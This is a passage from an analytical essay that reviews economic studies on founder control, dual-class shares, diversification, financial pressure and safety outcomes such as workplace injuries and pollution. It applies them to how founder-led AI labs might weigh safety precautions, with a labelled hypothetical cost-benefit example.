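Cautious investors might choose cautious companies, so Faccio and her colleagues also looked at what happened when an owner's investments changed. Heirs usually held fewer investments than the shareholders they succeeded, and their companies then took less risk. When an owner diversified by buying another company, the owner's existing companies took more risk. The researchers acknowledged that no single check was conclusive, but all of them suggested that companies take more risk when their owners are more diversified.

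Most of Zuckerberg's fortune is in Meta and most of Musk's is in SpaceX and Tesla, so by this logic both should be cautious. But SpaceX's spending on AI doesn't look cautious, and an average across tens of thousands of European companies is a poor guide to a few people famous for large bets. Dual-class shares, which carry unequal votes, can also weaken this restraint by letting dominant shareholders sell stock and spread their wealth without losing control. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka's *Large shareholder diversification, corporate risk taking* studied companies that switched to such shares and found that those whose insiders sold a lot increased their capital spending.

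Founders who also manage their companies seem to produce more extreme results. *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) builds on models of group decisions by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. If every executive judges projects correctly 80% of the time, an executive who decides alone approves 80% of the good projects and 20% of the bad ones. If two executives must agree, and their mistakes are independent, they approve 64% of the good projects and 4% of the bad ones. Requiring a second approval therefore stops four-fifths of the bad projects that one executive would have approved, but also a fifth of the good ones.

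Adams and colleagues looked for this pattern in 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999. They treated chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the company, were the only manager on the board, or also held the other top titles. Founding the company mattered most. After adjusting for industry, size, age, debt and other factors, they found that when a founder was in charge, stock returns strayed 18.5% further from what the market's movements would predict. Within the same company over time, returns were about 22% more variable. The fifth of companies with the most powerful chief executives included both the best and the worst performers.

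This study is the closest the research comes to a statistical test of the spread hypothesis, and its results support the hypothesis. The effect almost disappeared in industries that give managers little freedom, such as oil refining, and was strong in those that give them a lot. AI developers can release most models without anyone's permission, so they probably belong in the second group. But the study measured stock returns, and nobody knows whether safety decisions vary in the same way.

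If they do, even a modest increase in spread could make rare disasters much more common. Suppose the quality of companies' decisions follows a bell curve and founders widen it by 22%. Decisions three standard deviations below the average would then become about five times as common, and so would decisions equally far above it.

Founders also tend to invest more. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, studied 2,327 large listed American companies from 1992 to 2002. Founders ran 361 of them for at least part of that period. These companies spent up to 22% more on research and development and up to 38% more on buildings and equipment. Their stocks beat comparable ones by 4.4% a year after adjustments for industry, age, ownership and other differences. Investors did not react badly to the companies' acquisitions.

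Success might keep founders in their jobs, which would make them look better than they are. Fahlenbrach therefore estimated founders' effect on investment using two facts that predict whether a founder is still in charge but should not themselves affect investment today: whether the company bore a founder's name when it went public, and whether it was incorporated before 1940, in which case its founders were probably dead. The name may be less reliable than the date, because founders who name a company after themselves may also run it differently.

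These results support the claim that founders can be patient, since research often takes years to produce returns, but they do not show what founders are patient about. A lab's research budget can pay for a longer safety evaluation or a faster successor model, and its accounts may record both as research and development.

### Owners with more votes than shares

A founder with a control wedge, meaning a larger share of the votes than of the profits, can make decisions whose losses fall mostly on other people. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick compiled a list of American dual-class companies from 1994 to 2002, more than 6% of all listed companies. They found that a company's value rose with its insiders' share of the profits and fell with their share of the votes. The evidence was statistically weaker when they used outside predictors of dual-class status to separate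 cause from effect.

Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, used the same list to find out how the value disappeared. Officers and directors at 503 companies held an average of 66.8% of the votes but only 39.4% of the cash-flow rights. The researchers divided the first figure by the second and tested whether companies with a higher ratio treated outside shareholders worse:

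| Outcome | Sample | Effect of raising the ratio by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Value to shareholders of an extra dollar of company cash | 503 companies | 8 cents lower |
| Chief executive's annual pay | 150 companies | $1.05 million higher |
| Stock return in the five days around an acquisition announcement | 410 deals | 1.0 percentage point lower |
| Chance that the stock falls on the announcement | 410 deals | About 6 percentage points higher |

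The cash result is the least certain of the four. The effect on pay is large, because the average chief executive in that sample earned $3.5 million a year.

Half of the companies in this sample had a ratio below 1.7, and a quarter had one above 2.3. Among the founders who control AI labs, Liang has a ratio of about 1.3 at DeepSeek, Musk about 2.1 at SpaceX and Zuckerberg about 4.5 at Meta. If these old patterns still hold, shareholders have the most reason to worry at Meta and the least at DeepSeek.

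Wasted cash and expensive acquisitions hurt investors, not the public. But one result is relevant to safety discipline because it concerns how insiders respond to bad news. Masulis and colleagues looked at the quarter of acquisitions with the worst stock market reactions. Companies whose insiders had the least excess voting power had a predicted 9.3% chance of calling off the deal, compared with 0.6% for companies whose insiders had the most.

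A founder who announces a model and then hears objections faces a similar choice, and this finding suggests that excess votes make it easier to go ahead. However, it rests on only 24 canceled deals out of 434, and the bad news came from investors. A founder who can ignore investors' reaction to an acquisition can also ignore their impatience for a product, as the strengthening hypothesis predicts.

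Economists still disagree about whether dual-class shares are harmful overall. In *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, a review posted in September 2026, Adams and Ferreira call the evidence on the shares' value inconclusive. They suspect that researchers have focused too much on founders who entrench themselves and too little on founders' visions for their companies. A founder's vision can justify letting the founder keep voting control after investors lose patience, but in AI the vision may also be the source of the danger. Musk's, for example, includes building a technology that he expects to become uncontrollable.

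### How a founder might weigh a precaution

An invented example shows how a founder's financial interests can conflict with outsiders' safety. None of its numbers comes from a study or a real company. Suppose a lab could run extra tests before it releases a model:

- The tests cost the company *c* = $50 million, including lost sales.
- They reduce the probability of a serious accident by *d* = 1 percentage point.
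- An accident would cost the company *L* = $10 billion and outsiders *H* = $100 billion.
- The founder owns a share *a* = 0.4 of the company.
- Skipping the tests brings the founder a private gain of *B* = $25 million, perhaps from the prestige of launching first.
- The founder gives a dollar of harm to outsiders a weight of *w*, compared with a dollar of personal loss. To begin with, *w* is zero.

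The tests save the company *dL* on average and cost it *c*, and the founder receives a share *a* of the difference. They also spare outsiders *dH* on average, which the founder values at *wdH*. So the founder runs the tests if

*a*(*dL* − *c*) + *wdH* > *B*.

For the company, the tests are a good investment, because they save an average of $100 million and cost $50 million. For society they are a bargain, with an average benefit of $1.1 billion. But the founder's share of the company's net gain is only $20 million, less than the $25 million private gain, so the founder skips them. Small changes can reverse that choice:

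| Founder's situation | Left side | Runs the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $20 million | No |
| Owns 90% of the company | $45 million | Yes |
| Gives outsiders a weight of 0.01 | $30 million | Yes |
| Accident costs the company only $4 billion | −$4 million | No |
| The same, but owns 90% | −$9 million | No |
| The same, but owns 40% and gives outsiders a weight of 0.03 | $26 million | Yes |

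In the first three rows, a wide control wedge is dangerous because the founder bears too little of a loss that would badly hurt the company. The founder would find the tests worthwhile with an ownership share of just over 50%, or by counting each dollar of harm to other people as a little more than half a cent of personal loss.

In the last three rows the tests cost the company more than they save it, so more ownership makes the founder less willing to run them. Closing the wedge would not help here, because the company itself bears so little of the harm. *Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) gives the example of drug companies whose aggressive opioid marketing caused social costs far above their legal liabilities. A catastrophe caused by AI could create an even larger gap, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth.

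*Firm Ownership and Pollution* sets out a theory with the same implication. A large shareholder gives up more profit than a small one for the same improvement in air quality, and so wants the company to spend less on it. In a society of *N* people, someone who owns 1/*N* of the company and suffers 1/*N* of the pollution will want the company to spend the amount that is best for everyone. A founder with most of the shares is about as far from that position as an owner can be, and so will want it to spend less than that, unless the founder also cares about other people for non-financial reasons.

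An ordinary company could also wrongly skip the tests in the original example. Its managers would run them if they considered only shareholders' long-term wealth. But if they needed good results this quarter and gave a possible future loss only 40% of its true weight, the tests would seem to save $40 million and cost $50 million. A founder who cannot be dismissed has less reason to undervalue future losses in this way. Founder control therefore helps if pressure for quick results distorts the decision more than the founder's private gain does.

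The formula also treats *d* as known, but people at a lab are likely to disagree about it. If the founder believes the tests would reduce the risk by only half a percentage point, the company's expected saving equals the cost. Even a founder who gives outsiders a weight of 0.01 would then skip the tests. A well-meaning founder can make this mistake, and a board or safety team with real power is useful mainly because it might catch it.

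### Injuries when companies are short of money or time

Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel used workplace injuries, which American companies must record, to study how financial pressure affects safety precautions. They compared companies that only just met stock analysts' profit forecasts, and so were more likely to have strained to meet them, with companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), which reprints an article by the two researchers, reports a sample of 868 companies, with 35,350 annual records from individual workplaces.

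Injury and illness rates were 5% to 15% higher when a company just met or narrowly beat its forecast. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports rates of about one worker in 24 at these companies and one in 27 at others, based on data from 2002 to 2011. At a company with 10,000 workers, that means about 46 more people injured or ill in a year.

In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel explained that managers and employees chasing a target give safety too little attention. They pointed to heavier workloads and cuts in safety spending. The comparison with companies that missed their forecasts makes it less likely that poor business alone caused the injuries. But companies that narrowly meet forecasts may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

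This is some of the best evidence for the strengthening hypothesis, although it concerns quarterly targets rather than founders. SSI and DeepSeek have no public shareholders or quarterly forecasts, while SpaceX and Meta have both. Musk and Zuckerberg can survive a missed forecast, but their staff may still rush to avoid one.

A shortage of money has a similar effect. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rose with a company's debt and after unexpected falls in its cash flow, and declined after unexpected gains. Companies with more injuries were also worth substantially less, so owners had a financial reason to prevent injuries. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that injuries increased after companies broke the terms of their loans and lenders pressed them to cut costs. Lenders can apply this pressure even when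 a founder controls the shareholder vote.

Private equity buyouts offer evidence on how safety changes when a company leaves the stock market. In a buyout, an investment firm buys the whole company, usually with borrowed money, and plans to sell it within several years. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found a large and lasting fall in injury rates after buyouts of listed American companies, along with fewer violations of safety rules. Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall at 11% to 15%.

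In the 2018 version of their paper, Cohn and colleagues reported no such improvement at companies that had already been private. They linked the difference to relief from the stock market's short-term demands. The job cuts were mostly at workplaces where the risk of injury was low, which suggests that the new owners didn't improve the figures just by closing dangerous ones.

Safety improved after these buyouts gave companies a single controlling owner, which weakens any general claim that concentrated control is dangerous. But the new owners were private equity firms, not founders. Such firms can dismiss the chief executive, and they have to satisfy a future buyer. Cohn and colleagues found that companies with larger drops in injuries were more likely to return to the stock market, so the owners probably profited from the improvement. At SpaceX, nobody can dismiss Musk, and he does not need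 to prepare the company for a buyer.

Plenty of money does not guarantee safety either, if the reward for speed is large enough. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* examines American metal mines, where world prices change for reasons no single mine controls. A higher price brings in cash that could pay for precautions, but it also makes lost production more expensive. Injuries and safety violations rose substantially with prices, but injuries fell when a mine received extra cash without any change in the value of its output.

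AI labs in 2026 resemble mines during a price boom. Investors have offered them enormous sums, so they should be able to afford testing, but a lead in the market may be worth even more. A founder's fortune relieves a shortage of cash, but not the pressure to gain that lead. Liang could pay for DeepSeek's early research without investors, but the lab still released R1 without publishing safety results.

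How a company pays its managers can add to the problem. *Production and externalities* models companies that cannot easily observe what their managers do and therefore pay them for results, which can encourage practices that are profitable but harm society. A founder who runs a company and owns much of it should not need such an incentive. But Musk has one at SpaceX, and none of the targets for his stock awards concerns AI safety.

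### Pollution, and whom owners protect

Pollution is a better comparison for AI than workplace injuries, because many of the victims have no connection to the company. In *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, Shive and Forster (2019) compared greenhouse gas emissions from American companies between 2007 and 2016, adjusting for industry, location, year and many company characteristics. The comparison of carbon emissions also adjusted for the companies' size and output, according to Roddel's *Independent, private firms pollute less than public firms, study shows*. Independent private companies were less likely than listed ones to pollute or to incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency.

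Private companies owned by investment firms did no better than listed ones, even though injuries fell after buyouts. One explanation is that injuries cost the company money, while most of the damage from greenhouse gases falls on other people. An owner who plans to sell the company will fix problems that reduce its price and may leave the rest alone. If that is right, private equity owners respond to *L* in the formula and ignore *H*, and the good injury record of buyouts is less encouraging for AI than it looks.

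It is harder to explain why the independent private companies polluted less. They usually have few owners, and the theory in *Firm Ownership and Pollution* predicts that such companies will pollute more. Perhaps their owners care about more than money, or perhaps small shareholders in listed companies have too little influence for their preferences to matter. Founders presumably own some of these private companies, but Shive and Forster did not compare founders with other private owners, so the result is not direct evidence about founder control.

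Among listed companies, emissions were lower where mutual funds owned more of the stock and where the board was larger. These results favor more oversight, but they don't prove that funds or directors caused the reduction, since cleaner companies may attract such investors. Still, founder control weakens both groups.

*Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (Berrone, Cruz and colleagues, 2010) compared 194 listed American companies that had to report their emissions between 1998 and 2002. Family-controlled companies had better environmental records than the others, especially at the local level. The researchers attributed this to "socioemotional wealth", the family's attachment to its reputation, identity and influence. In Ruvinsky's *Unsoiled Reputations*, one of the researchers suggested that people behave better when the public knows whom to blame, and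 that anonymity lets them hide.

So a private benefit of control can sometimes favor safety. In the example of the extra tests, a founder who would be ashamed of an accident has a smaller or even negative *B*. Musk is well known, and New Mexico's lawsuit over Grok's images names him personally. But this effect may be weaker for AI labs, because families were most careful where they were likely to meet the people they might harm, and the victims of a misused AI model could be anywhere.

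A good reputation with neighbors also does not guarantee good treatment of employees. IESE's *Social responsibility in family firms* (2015) reports that Cruz, Berrone and two other researchers later found that family firms were less likely than others to adopt social practices that benefit people inside the company. An AI founder might similarly publish a respectable model card and still ignore the safety staff.

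### How far these findings apply to AI labs

Founders who keep control of their companies are not a random sample, partly because they often choose when to leave. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2009), in *Understanding the relationship between founder-CEOs and firm performance*, used the number of a company's founders and the proportion who had died to estimate how performance affects a founder's tenure. Good performance made founders less likely to remain chief executive. Fahlenbrach had worried about the opposite effect. Simple comparisons may therefore make founders look worse for profits than they are. The equivalent bias for safety is unknown, since a founder might leave after a quarrel over safety or stay because nobody dared to challenge them about it.

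Most of the financial studies also leave out companies that failed early. For their 2005 article, Adams and colleagues started with the 1998 Fortune 500 and looked back to 1992, so a company that collapsed in between could not appear. They reasoned that this made their result conservative, because companies with the most variable results are the most likely to disappear. That is a fair defense of their estimate of variability, but a study of safety would need to include the missing failures. Of the 372 founder chief executives in Fahlenbrach's sample, 4% led companies that went bankrupt and 19% led companies that merged or were acquired. All of these companies were already large and listed, whereas SSI and Thinking Machines are much younger and have not reached that stage.

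A company with 1,000 workers can expect about 40 injuries a year at the rates Caskey and Ozel found, so its managers see the results of neglect quickly and can correct it. The worst AI accidents, by contrast, may happen once or never, so a lab could neglect precautions for years with no visible result. The findings probably apply better to frequent, smaller harms, such as bad advice or abusive images, than to a catastrophe.

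There are also far too few AI labs for the methods used in these studies. If five labs each faced a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, there would be an 86% chance of three years without one. If founder control doubled the risk at all five, the chance would still be 74%. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost useless for distinguishing the two cases. Researchers would learn more by recording smaller failures and tests that labs skipped.
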